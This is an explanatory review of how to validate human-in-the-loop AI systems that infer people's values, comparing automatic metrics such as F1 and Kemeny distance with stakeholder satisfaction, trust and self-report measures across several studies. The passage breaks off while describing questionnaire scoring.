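# Stakeholder Satisfaction and User Trust as Measures of Human-in-the-Loop Value Alignment Systems

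## What value inference is and what it means to validate it

Value inference is the task of working out, from what people do and say, which values matter in a particular decision and how much weight each person gives them. A value is a standard such as freedom, safety or cost-effectiveness that guides what a person chooses and how they justify the choice. A person's value preferences are the relative importance they give to different values, often written as a ranking. Two people who care about both freedom and safety can disagree about a mask mandate because one ranks freedom first and the other ranks safety first.

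AI researchers want such rankings for two main purposes. One is to give a software agent the priorities of the person it acts for, such as how much they care about privacy. The other is to give a public body that sets rules for many people some account of what the group cares about. Both are part of value alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Many of the proposed systems are human-in-the-loop, meaning that people answer questions, correct errors or reconsider while the system forms its result.

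Such a system is hard to validate because there is no record of a person's true values to check its output against. Developers can compare the output with a substitute, such as rankings that human readers inferred from the same evidence. They can also ask the people concerned whether they are satisfied with the result, or trust the system enough to depend on it.

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI system should align with. They propose to treat values as the most abstract of the three, goals as values applied to a specific situation, and preferences as priorities among options. Under these definitions, safety is a value, keeping intensive care wards below capacity is a goal, and favouring a curfew over closing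 schools is a preference. Value preferences are more abstract than preferences among options because they rank the values themselves.

### The three steps

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, set out the framework that most later work starts from. It uses behavioural data, by which they mean people's choices and the justifications people give for them. They prefer this to asking people how they rank their values, because questionnaires tend to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do. The framework goes from this data to a group ranking of values in three steps.

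*Identification* settles which values bear on the decision. Psychologists and ethicists have drawn up lists of basic values meant to hold across cultures, but Liscio and colleagues consider them too generic for practical work such as designing policy. They want a list made for the context, with the active involvement of a representative set of stakeholders. (A stakeholder is anyone whose values the system infers or whom the use of the result affects, whether or not they ever touch the system.)

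*Estimation* works out how each person ranks the values on the list. Choices alone are weak evidence of this ranking, since a vote against a curfew could equally reflect a love of freedom or a worry about lost wages. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that recover a person's aims from their actions, also cannot feasibly estimate someone's values and rationality at the same time, so an odd choice may reflect an unusual value or a mistake. Liscio and colleagues therefore emphasize justifications, because people usually express values in language.

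*Aggregation* combines the individual rankings into one for the group, which requires choosing an ethical principle. Suppose four people give safety a weight of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fifth gives it 0.2. A utilitarian rule minimises the total distance between the consensus and the individuals. It returns 0.8, which is far from the fifth person's weight. An egalitarian rule minimises the distance to the person furthest from the consensus. It returns 0.5, which none of the five chose. Liscio and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest computing several consensus rankings where people cluster around different ones. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, in which each person also states how far they are willing to move from their own position.

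In the same work, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues separate how much weight a person gives a value from what the person thinks that value implies. In their example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, and score each option from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. One friend gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other two values 0.2 each. He thinks he drives badly, so on safety he scores the private car 3 and car sharing 5. If we multiply his scores by his weights and add them up, car sharing wins by 4.4 to 3.6. If we swap only the two safety scores, as if he thought he was a good driver, the private car wins by 4.8 to 3.2, even though his value ranking is unchanged. A system could therefore get a person's ranking right and still predict the wrong choice.

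Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the related complaint that the three steps leave out learning which decisions are in line with a given value. Their method learns this from people's comparisons and assumes that members of a society nearly agree about what each value means. That may hold in medicine, their example, but the four friends do not agree at all on whether a private car is safe.

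### Why computation alone will not do

Liscio and colleagues argue that running the three steps as a pipeline from data to a group ranking is unlikely to give good estimates, for reasons that concern people more than algorithms.

Values are often implicit. People act on them without stating them, so the evidence may be missing from the data, and a better model cannot recover it. Values also depend on context. Someone who generally puts freedom before safety may reverse the order in a pandemic, and then a ranking estimated from their ordinary behaviour would mislead the people drafting pandemic rules. Finally, values can be emergent, meaning that a person may form or discover them only when a concrete situation makes them think. This is the hardest problem for evaluation, because there may be no settled ranking when the system first tries to infer one.

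Liscio and colleagues would remedy this by making reflection and deliberation part of the inference. In self-reflection, a software agent tells a person its tentative interpretation of their behaviour and asks concrete questions about it, such as why they chose a particular option on a particular occasion. In deliberation, people learn about their own position by disagreeing with others who rank values differently. Because online debate is often polarised and human moderators are scarce, they suggest artificial moderators that add targeted comments to keep a discussion going. They call this arrangement hybrid intelligence, meaning that people and machines compensate for each other's weaknesses.

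The 2023 paper is a proposal that appeared in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas and reports no experiment. McKinlay and colleagues also say that people struggle to express values outside concrete examples, but they cite the 2023 paper for this, so their review adds little independent support. Still, the argument matters for measuring success, because if taking part changes what people think they value, a record made beforehand may no longer describe them afterwards.

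### Amber and the COVID-19 rules

Liscio and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imaginary consultation in which policy makers are preparing COVID-19 regulations. The rules must respect hard limits, such as the number of intensive care beds, and should also fit the values of citizens, healthcare providers, transit authorities and small businesses. The policy makers open an online deliberation where participants discuss the effects of proposed rules and vote on them. The system makes a first estimate of participants' values from their discussion and votes.

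For one participant, Amber, the estimated ranking differs noticeably from the group's. Her agent, a program that works on her behalf, looks into the difference. Suppose that Amber voted against closing schools, and that the system inferred that she puts freedom first while the group puts safety first.

The error may be in identification. Perhaps Amber is thinking of children who have nowhere quiet to study at home, but the list of values does not include fairness. The system would then have assigned her vote to the nearest value on the list, and more data about her would not correct the error until someone added fairness.

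The problem may lie in estimation. Fairness is on the list, and Amber wrote a comment about it, but the language model misinterpreted her comment. Liscio and colleagues mention a model that handles a minority language poorly. In such cases, the agent can ask her for more information, such as why she upvoted a particular comment, or show her which values the system found in her arguments.

The problem may instead lie in aggregation. In that case, Amber disputes that she is so far from the rest, and the group's ranking needs another look. One possible fix is to switch from a utilitarian to an egalitarian rule.

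Amber's ranking may still differ from the group's after all this, not because of an error but because she disagrees with most people. The exercise has at least made her think about where she stands. Liscio and colleagues insist that adjustments to the process should not be fully automatic and that the relevant stakeholders should take part in them.

The check in this example is weak because it begins only when there is a discrepancy. If the system had misread Amber in a way that put her close to the group, her agent would have had no reason to look. *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio's (2024) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, changes the example so that the agents check every participant's inferred values, whether or not they stand out. Liscio also revises the steps to identification, classification (detecting the values in a written justification)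 and estimation, and leaves any grouping of participants until each has confirmed their own profile. Amber's third possible complaint therefore becomes that she disagrees with some part of her own estimated preferences.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking that it works as specified, and validate it by checking that it satisfies the people it serves. Liscio and colleagues apply both checks to value inference. In the example of the five people and their weights for safety, if the specification calls for the egalitarian rule and the program returns 0.5, the program passes verification. Validation depends on whether the five people find 0.5 acceptable, and they may well reject it.

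"The people it serves" could mean different groups. The conference paper refers to the satisfaction of users, while *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, a short companion piece by Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), refers to "stakeholders". The users of a consultation system might be the policy makers who read its output, while Amber has to live under the resulting rules. Both papers also call for a satisfaction criterion, a point at which the results are good enough to act on, but leave it as an open research problem.

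### Satisfaction, trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Satisfaction here is a stakeholder's judgement that the inferred values, or the process that produced them, are acceptable. The older ISO (1998) usability standard similarly measured satisfaction by how acceptable users find using a product. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions because they expect it to serve their aims. Amber may be satisfied that her profile describes her values fairly and still not trust her agent enough to let it vote for her.

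Satisfaction and trust are easy to confuse. IRIT's *In use qualities from ISO/IEC 25010* summarises a standard's quality model in which trust is a component of satisfaction, alongside usefulness, pleasure and comfort. A single satisfaction score based on that model could not separate Amber's two attitudes.

Researchers also disagree about what trust is. "Willingness to be vulnerable" comes from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition is the most widely used, according to Lee and See's *Trust in automation*. Lee and See instead define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by proposing that willingness results when a person weighs this attitude against the risk they perceive. All of these accounts involve risk,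 and Jacovi and Miller's *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes it a strict condition, so there is no trust where a person perceives no risk. If Amber approves her profile but has nothing to lose if it is wrong, her approval may show satisfaction but hardly trust.

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, while trust is a person's attitude toward it. Either can exist without the other. Jacovi and Miller call a system trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a statement of what it should do, if it is capable of fulfilling that contract. In their example, a user trusts a model's predictions because the interface looks polished. They call this trust unwarranted because it would stay the same if the predictions got worse behind the same interface. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is.

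Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, while delegation is handing the system the decision. Trust makes both more likely but does not determine either. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but do not have time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person with no alternative may rely on a system they distrust.

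There is some evidence that trust and reliance can differ. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2003 experiment in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because it was easy to reach and let them stay anonymous. Usage counts could similarly overstate people's trust in a value inference system if it is the most convenient way for them to be heard.

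### Four answers to what counts as success

One standard for a successful value inference system is that its output matches stored reference data, such as rankings that human readers have derived from the same choices and justifications. Another is that the people whose values it inferred find the result, or the process that produced it, acceptable. A more demanding standard is that those people trust the system enough to let it decide something on their behalf. Under the last standard, their approval counts only where the system deserves it, so they must accept a good account of their values and reject a bad one.

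## The case for automatic metrics, and where they stop

An automatic metric is a score that a program computes from stored reference data, without consulting the person whose values the system inferred. Developers have good reasons to start with these scores.

Automatic metrics let developers compare many versions of a system with little effort. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested whether a system detects values better when it reads a whole document than when it reads one sentence. They used 14,569 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, which annotators had labelled with the 19 basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used theory. The experiment varied the amount of context, the size of the model and whether it received written guidance about the values. They trained each of the resulting 12 versions of a classifier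 three times and tested three large language models (LLMs) under the same conditions. Whole documents raised the classifiers' scores by 2.5 to 3.8 points out of 100 but did not consistently help the LLMs. A panel of volunteers would not read that many versions of the output, and their satisfaction ratings would probably be too noisy to reveal a gain of three points.

The scores are also repeatable, so another team can later run a new system on the same sentences and compare the results directly. Automatic scoring makes large comparisons possible too. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare 33 LLMs on 27 value dimensions, though the study measured the values that models express in their own answers, not how well models infer people's values.

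Finally, flattery does not affect an automatic metric that compares a system's output with stored reference data, but it can affect a person's rating. If a system told Amber, the participant in the imaginary COVID-19 consultation, that she cares deeply about fairness, she might approve even if it had misinterpreted her comments.

### F1 and Kemeny distance

For systems that detect values in text, the usual score is F1. Suppose that readers found fairness in 10 of the comments in a consultation. The system labels 8 comments with fairness, and the readers agree with 6 of those labels. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 6/8 or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the fairness comments that it found, is 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

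F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot get a high F1 by labelling every comment "fairness". With several values, macro-F1 averages their individual F1 scores, which gives a rare value as much weight as a common one. Micro-F1 pools all the labels before computing a single score.

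To compare two rankings, researchers can use the Kemeny distance, which goes through the values pair by pair. Let x<sub>jk</sub> be 1 if the first ranking puts value j above value k, −1 if it puts j below k, and 0 if it ties them. Let y<sub>jk</sub> be the same for the second ranking. The distance is

d = ½ Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>jk</sub> − y<sub>jk</sub>|

The sums count each pair of values twice, once in each order, and the ½ corrects for this. A pair adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings put it in opposite orders, 1 if only one of them ties it, and 0 if they agree. Five values form ten pairs, so the distance between two rankings of them runs from 0 to 20.

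Suppose Amber ranks fairness first, freedom second and safety third, while the system puts freedom first and ties the other two. The two rankings put fairness and freedom in opposite orders, which adds 2 to the distance between them. Amber puts fairness above safety while the system ties them, which adds 1. Both put freedom above safety, which adds nothing. The distance is 3, out of a possible 6 for three values.

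The formula weights all pairs equally. The system loses 2 points whether it swaps a person's first and second values or their fourth and fifth, although the person may mind the first mistake much more.

### The Dutch energy-policy study

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held an online consultation about its future energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them gave written reasons for at least one of their choices, for a total of 3,229 reasons. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used these data to test several ways of estimating each participant's value ranking. Their classifiers are now dated, since they belong to the generation of BERT, an early language model that researchers trained further for each task. But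 the study covers every step from choices and reasons to a ranking, and not all of its problems come from the classifiers.

Four annotators had read the reasons and agreed on a list of 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept five common ones: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone takes charge of the energy system), cooperation, and self-determination (residents decide for themselves).

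Most of their methods start from a *value-option matrix*, a table with a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it is not. They counted a value as relevant if annotators had found it in at least 20 of the reasons participants gave for the option. Every participant therefore starts with the same matrix. The table below shows the matrix with the points one participant gives each option in the paper's numerical example.

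| Value | Municipality leads (10 points) | Residents do it themselves (20) | Market decides (30) | Large-scale generation in a few places (20) | Energy storage (0) | Become a major supplier (20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
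| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The *choices-only* method scores each value by adding up the points of every option to which it is relevant. Cooperation, for example, gets 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. The participant's estimated ranking is then cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, self-determination.

The *reasons-only* method ignores the points and ranks the values by how often they come up in the participant's reasons.

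The other three methods combine the two sources and favour the reasons when the sources conflict. Liscio and colleagues base this preference on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is, in part, to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If that is right, the values behind a considered choice should appear in the person's explanation of it.

The *tie-breaking* method makes the smallest change. If leadership and cooperation both score 80, and the participant mentions cooperation but not leadership, cooperation ranks higher.

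A more drastic method lets a participant's reasons overrule their choices. In the numerical example, suppose the participant explains the 30 points for the market with a single reason, which mentions only leadership. The choices-only ranking puts cost-effectiveness and cooperation above leadership, and the matrix lists both as relevant to the market option. The method treats this as a sign that the matrix is wrong about this participant and changes those two entries to 0. Cost-effectiveness drops to 70 points, level with nature and landscape. Leadership stays at 60, cooperation drops to 50 and self-determination stays at 30. Cooperation falls from second place to fourth, and the Kemeny distance between the old and new rankings is 5.

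The remaining method resolves *conflicts between reasons*. If someone supports the municipal option because of leadership and the residents' option because of self-determination, the two reasons seem to imply opposite rankings, so the method removes self-determination from the first option and leadership from the second. Liscio and colleagues also tested a combined method, which resolves conflicts between reasons, then gives reasons priority over choices, and finally breaks any ties.

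To compare the methods, they asked two evaluators who knew the consultation to read participants' points and reasons and judge pairs of values. The evaluators could put either value first, call a tie or say they did not know, and they did not see the methods' rankings. On the pairs where the evaluators agreed with each other, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the choices-only method did.

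The choices-only method is a weak baseline, however. Because the matrix lists cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six options, the method ranks it first, or joint first, for every participant, however they divide their points. Since the combined method cannot have matched more than 100% of the pairs, choices alone can have matched at most 38%, hardly better than guessing among three possible answers. The reasons-only method did almost as well as the combined one. The study is therefore good evidence that a system should use people's explanations, but rather weak evidence about how to combine them with choices.

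In that comparison, the methods used the annotators' labels. A system in use would have to label the reasons itself, so Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch BERT-style model, to do it. RobBERT reached a micro-F1 of 0.64, and two English models trained on translated reasons reached 0.65.

They also proposed a strategy for choosing whom to question when the system cannot question everyone. It picks the participants whose choices-only and reasons-only rankings are furthest apart in Kemeny distance, asks them whether the system labelled their reasons correctly, and trains the classifier on their answers. In a simulation with 39 participants per round, this did no better than random selection on F1 or ranking quality. A large distance may be a poor sign of error. The strategy tended to select people who had written few reasons, because that leaves most values tied in the reasons-only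 ranking and puts it far from the choices-only ranking.

### Faults that a better study could repair

These results compare a system's output with the judgments of people who read about the participants. No participant saw a ranking, and even in the simulated questioning, the "answers" were the annotators' labels from the dataset. In the previous section's terms, this is closer to verification than to validation.

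The human judgements were also inconsistent. The two evaluators judged 269 of the same pairs and agreed on 122 (45%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.247. Liscio and colleagues based their main comparison on the 122 agreed pairs to reduce the effect of individual bias. This is understandable, but it removes the participants' most ambiguous priorities, which a system in use could not skip. The researchers had already set aside the 281 judgements, out of 1,047, in which an evaluator answered "I do not know".

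The benchmark for the questioning strategy was circular. Each participant's target was the ranking that the combined method produced from the labels of a classifier trained on all the data. Getting closer to the target meant that the system, given part of the data, was approaching the ranking it would produce with all of it, and both rankings could be wrong about the participant. The classifier had trained on the annotators' own labels, so the small average distance (1.88) between the targets and the rankings based on those labels is less reassuring.

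Much of this can be fixed. A new study could use more evaluators, keep the pairs on which they disagree, start from a less uniform matrix and take its benchmark from outside the system. Clearer material would help too. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators had a guide to ten of Schwartz's values while choosing the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts. Two annotators read each text, and they picked the same value 62.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.582. Choosing the main value of a short text is easier than ranking a stranger's priorities, so the two studies are not strictly comparable. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, offer more direct evidence that instructions matter. When they clarified a vague set of rules for labelling political texts, agreement rose among people and between people and LLMs.

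Developers can also correct a poor choice of score. A policy maker reading consultation results will want to know how often each value came up and which groups appealed to it most, but F1 does not show whether a system measures these correctly. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, changed only the thresholds at which a classifier counts a value as present. The threshold that gave the best macro-F1 on their tuning data overcounted mentions of values by 28% on the test data. Another set of thresholds came within 1% of the correct total with the same macro-F1.

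Comparisons between groups were also wrong. In the expert labels, the value of novelty and excitement was 4.8 percentage points more common in manifestos than in news. The difference was 8.5 points in the classifier's labels, while the labels from the best LLM that Yeste and Rosso tried showed the value more often in news. In a consultation, a reversal like this could make small businesses seem keener on a value than healthcare workers when they are actually less keen. Developers can easily catch such errors by checking totals and group differences against annotated data as well as computing F1.

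Fixed tests can also stop being informative. Yao and colleagues found that four quite different LLMs scored almost the same on a static benchmark but differed clearly on questions that a program kept updating. Better test material can solve this problem too.

### Third-party labels as ground truth

Two annotators who agree about one of Amber's comments may both misjudge what she cares about. Adding more annotators would give a better estimate of how readers understand the comment, but not necessarily of what matters to her.

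Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured this gap for emotions. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions they had expressed in each post, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people and five LLMs then labelled each post. Scored against the writers' own labels, annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and racial group reached a macro-F1 of 0.32, those who differed on at least two of these traits reached 0.28, and the LLMs reached 0.40. The LLMs also tended to agree with one another more than the human annotators did, but this consistency did not guarantee that they had understood the writer.

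Values may be easier to infer than passing emotions, since people tend to hold them longer and leave more evidence of them. A high score is also harder to reach when there are 28 categories. Even so, the study gives a reason to doubt that a consultation's annotators can stand in for its participants, particularly those unlike the annotators.

One response to disagreement is to model it. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) uses more than 250,000 annotations of moral values to estimate each annotator's reliability and the most probable label for each text. The model starts from the weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. This sensibly discounts careless annotators, but it does not protect against mistakes that annotators share. If they all mistake a vote against closing schools for a vote for freedom, the model will assign the label "freedom" with high confidence.

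There may not be a single correct label. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people label the values in 5,211 posts from the social network X, and agreement was low. For example, annotators of a post saying that not all disabilities are visible all thought it strongly expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they were divided over whether it expressed humility. Epstein and colleagues regard both readings as valid. They built a model that adapts to each person using a few of their labels, and it predicted that person's other labels better than another person's labels or the majority's did.

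Their model predicts how someone reads other people's posts, not what that person values. But it suggests that value inference could take its reference data from the participants themselves. *AI and My Values* (2026), for example, compares an LLM's account of a person's values with the person's own answers to a value survey. A program can reuse the stored answers as often as needed, so the metric is still automatic, but asking the participants has improved it.

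Even a participant's own answers can go out of date. If Amber changes her mind during a deliberation, a system that correctly follows her new view will score lower when graded against her earlier answers. Some questions have no reference answer, such as whether to combine a group's rankings by a utilitarian or an egalitarian rule.

### Simulated people with known values

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about reference data by simulating people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did this to test their method for learning a society's value systems. In one simulation, 15 artificial firefighters weigh professionalism against saving lives at all costs. In another, 28 artificial agents weigh achievement, safety and comfort while driving a car. The researchers set the weights and defined how far each action serves each value, so they knew the right answer exactly.

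They scored the result on *representativeness*, the average share of an agent's preferences between pairs of behaviours that the learned value system reproduces. They also scored *coherence*, which applies the same idea to what each value means. Their method reached a representativeness of 0.968 for the firefighters and 0.908 for the drivers, higher than the two other learning methods they compared. Coherence ranged from 0.748 for comfort in the car to 0.967 for professionalism.

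Knowing the true values made it possible to find faults that real data might have hidden. In the firefighter simulation, on average only 47.1% of the learned value systems produced behaviour that was optimal by the true standard, although the rest came close. A developer would want to discover this before involving real people, and a method that cannot recover weights its designers chose is unlikely to recover Amber's.

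Success in the simulation is much less informative. By design, the artificial agents have fixed weights, add up their values, and share one understanding of what each value means, unlike the four friends in the previous section. An artificial firefighter also cannot change its mind when it sees its profile, or resent how the profile describes it.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), used real choices from a Swiss dataset, in which 388 travellers each chose between two train routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. When they fitted one value system to everybody, it agreed with 80.7% of the choices and scored a perfect 1.0 for coherence with the researchers' definitions. It also gave practically all the weight to comfort and none to time or money.

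It is hard to believe that none of the travellers cared about the fare. The researchers suggest that the likely cause is how they defined comfort. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of the two, the model determined which route was more comfortable, and it may have done so in whatever way best predicted the travellers' choices. Sorting the travellers into three groups raised the agreement to 84.5%, but nobody asked the travellers whether any of these descriptions fitted them.

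### Whether stronger language models change the argument

The F1 of 0.64 in the energy-policy study came from small classifiers trained on a few thousand Dutch sentences. A current LLM might well do better. But in their comparison of context and model size, Yeste and Rosso found that moving from a model with 12 billion parameters to one with 123 billion did not reliably improve value detection. Their models date from 2024 and 2025, so this is weak evidence about the best ones available now.

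Nakamura and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each, and gave the same instructions to 13 LLMs, 165 crowd workers and themselves, three doctoral students. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The LLMs and the students also disagreed over the same texts. They conclude that a mismatch between an LLM and a human label should not automatically count as the LLM's error, since the text or the instructions may be ambiguous.

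Similar results have appeared for judgements closer to value inference. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 52 people and an LLM judge rated model responses on the same five-point scale. Agreement, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, was 0.21 between the judge and the human raters and 0.10 between one human rater and another. The LLM could stand in for a human rater as well as another human could, but the low agreement among humans makes this an easy standard to meet.

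When models read as well as annotators do, the reference data limit what the metric can measure. A system that agrees with annotators as often as they agree with each other has little room for meaningful improvement in its score. If it became better than the annotators at understanding the writer, its score could even fall. In Li and colleagues' emotion study, the LLMs came closer to the writers' own labels than the human annotators did, so scoring the LLMs against the annotators would have counted some correct readings as mistakes.

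Stronger models weaken the case for treating human annotators as the standard, and they make it easy to get additional readings of every comment. But they do not supply what a participant left out. If Amber never mentioned the children she was thinking of, even a better model can only guess at her reason until someone asks her.

An LLM might one day infer people's values more accurately than they can report them. That would be a serious objection to relying on self-reports, but agreement with annotators could not show that an LLM had this ability. The evidence would have to come from the people whose values are being inferred, such as their later choices or their conclusions after reflection.

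Nakamura and colleagues propose running several LLMs on the same texts and sending people the cases on which the models disagree. A value inference system could likewise direct its questions to participants whose reasons the models interpret differently. This might find misread participants more reliably than the distance between choices and reasons did in the energy-policy study, because it would not select people merely for having written little.

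## The case for asking the people whose values were inferred

People have evidence about their own values that no annotator has. Amber knows why she voted against closing schools, while an annotator has to guess, and may guess from their own point of view.

Epstein and colleagues found signs of this among people who labelled posts from X. For 8 of the 19 values, including personal security, how much an annotator cared about the value helped predict whether they saw it in other people's posts. An annotator who cares a lot about personal security might therefore see it in Amber's comment even if she was writing about something else.

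The person can also spot mistakes that look reasonable to outsiders. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had an LLM draw conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories, then showed the users the results. The LLM mistook a detail in a job description that one user had pasted into a chat for a fact about that user, and it described another user's one-time request as a pattern. Annotators who saw only the chats might well have approved both conclusions.

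People sometimes recognise a value they could not have named beforehand. The process in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) produces "values cards", which describe what matters to a person in a particular context. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards and said the process had clarified what they cared about. This supports Liscio and colleagues' case for reflection, but it also makes the endorsements harder to interpret, because someone who has only just put a value into words has no earlier statement to check the card against.

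Another argument for asking people does not depend on their knowing themselves well. If a public body is going to cite Amber's values as a reason for a rule, she has some claim to a say in how it describes her. She might object that the description is false, or that it is true but none of the body's business. The ChatGPT users made both kinds of objection. They rated 166 inferences as accurate, all of which would count as successes in an accuracy score, but they thought that 23 of these were not worth the system knowing. They were also uncomfortable with 15 of the 166, including one about legal records that touched on a user's gender identity.

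This last argument supports a right to reject a description, but Amber may be entitled to have her profile withdrawn and still be mistaken about whether it fits her. Her rejection shows directly that she finds the profile unacceptable, but it is weaker evidence that the profile is inaccurate.

Some researchers prefer not to ask users whether a response reflects their values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* tailored an LLM's advice to individual people's values, and argues that users' answers to this question would also depend on other qualities of the response. To check whether the tailoring had worked, it instead had a second LLM rate how strongly each response expressed each value, and compared the ratings with the person's answers to a questionnaire.

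As a check on the LLM's ratings, 51 people rated the values in some of the same responses. Their ratings correlated moderately with the LLM's (0.48). They rated the targeted values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale in the tailored responses than in the untailored ones. By the LLM's ratings, the same kind of tailoring had raised the correlation between responses and value profiles from 0.13 to 0.37. These measures are on different scales, but the small difference in people's ratings leaves it unclear how much of the improvement a user would notice.

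The concern about mixed-up judgements is valid and applies to several of the results below. But the questionnaire answers are also self-reports. Researchers who rely on them still ask people about their values, only earlier and in general terms, and never find out whether those people accept the values inferred for them.

### What to ask, and in what form

A system with several outputs calls for more specific questions than "Are you satisfied?" The organisers of a consultation could ask Amber whether the list of values leaves out anything that mattered to her, whether the system's ranking fits how she thought about the decision, and whether the system explained her comments correctly. They could also ask whether she had a fair chance to correct mistakes.

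Suppose a system correctly ranks fairness as Amber's top value, but explains the ranking by citing a comment that was really about money. If asked about each, she would accept the ranking and reject the explanation. A developer would want to know this, since the same misreading could produce a wrong ranking for somebody else.

How a system reached a conclusion can matter to people as much as the conclusion. Monteiro and colleagues asked users to rate how comfortable they were with each inference on a five-point scale. The 12 inferences that users found intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17, while the 23 that they found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74. Fifteen of the 18 users asked how the system could have known such a thing. A person may therefore be unhappy with an accurate value profile because they did not expect that anyone could infer it from their writing.

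The form of the question matters too. The easiest form to use is an *agreement rating*, where people say how much they agree with a statement such as "this profile is accurate". It works for any output, and researchers can ask about several qualities separately. Monteiro and colleagues used six statements per inference, covering its accuracy, salience, usefulness, intrusiveness, comfort and surprise. Ratings for accuracy and usefulness were correlated at 0.65, but they differed often enough to identify the 23 inferences that were accurate but unwanted.

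Asking about each inference also reveals objections that an overall rating would hide. The average comfort rating was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 users were uncomfortable with at least one of the dozen or so inferences they rated.

In a *"like me" rating*, people judge how closely a description or a piece of text resembles them. People find this natural, and it suits systems that speak or write on someone's behalf. However, a response can match someone's tone but misrepresent their values.

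In a *blind choice*, people see two or more profiles without knowing where they came from and choose the best one. This prevents them from favouring a profile because a computer produced it, or because they produced it themselves. But the result is only relative, because someone who dislikes all the profiles still has to choose one.

The *correction rate* is the share of a profile's entries that the person changes. If Amber changes two of the five values in her ranking, the rate is 40%. Of the four measures, this is the most useful for repairing a system, because each correction shows where an error is. But a low rate may mean either that the profile is good or that the person was tired and pressed "accept".

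### A month of chat and 57 questions

*AI and My Values*, mentioned in the previous section, is a useful example because it applied three of these formats to the same people, using a method called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT).

In the study, 20 people exchanged text messages with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a good friend and did not mention values in the instructions, because they expected participants to reveal their values through how they talked about their work, families and hobbies. Participants had to complete at least eight sessions of five minutes or more. On average, they chatted for 3.3 hours in total and sent 159 messages. The time between a participant's first and last session ranged from 7 to 52 days and averaged 24, although the study is usually summarised as a month of chat.

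The participants also completed the revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which gave the researchers a baseline. The questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. For example, one describes someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy, and another describes someone who wants to protect the natural environment. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

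Some people give high ratings to everything, so the scoring corrects for this:

value score = average for the value's three items − average for all 57 items

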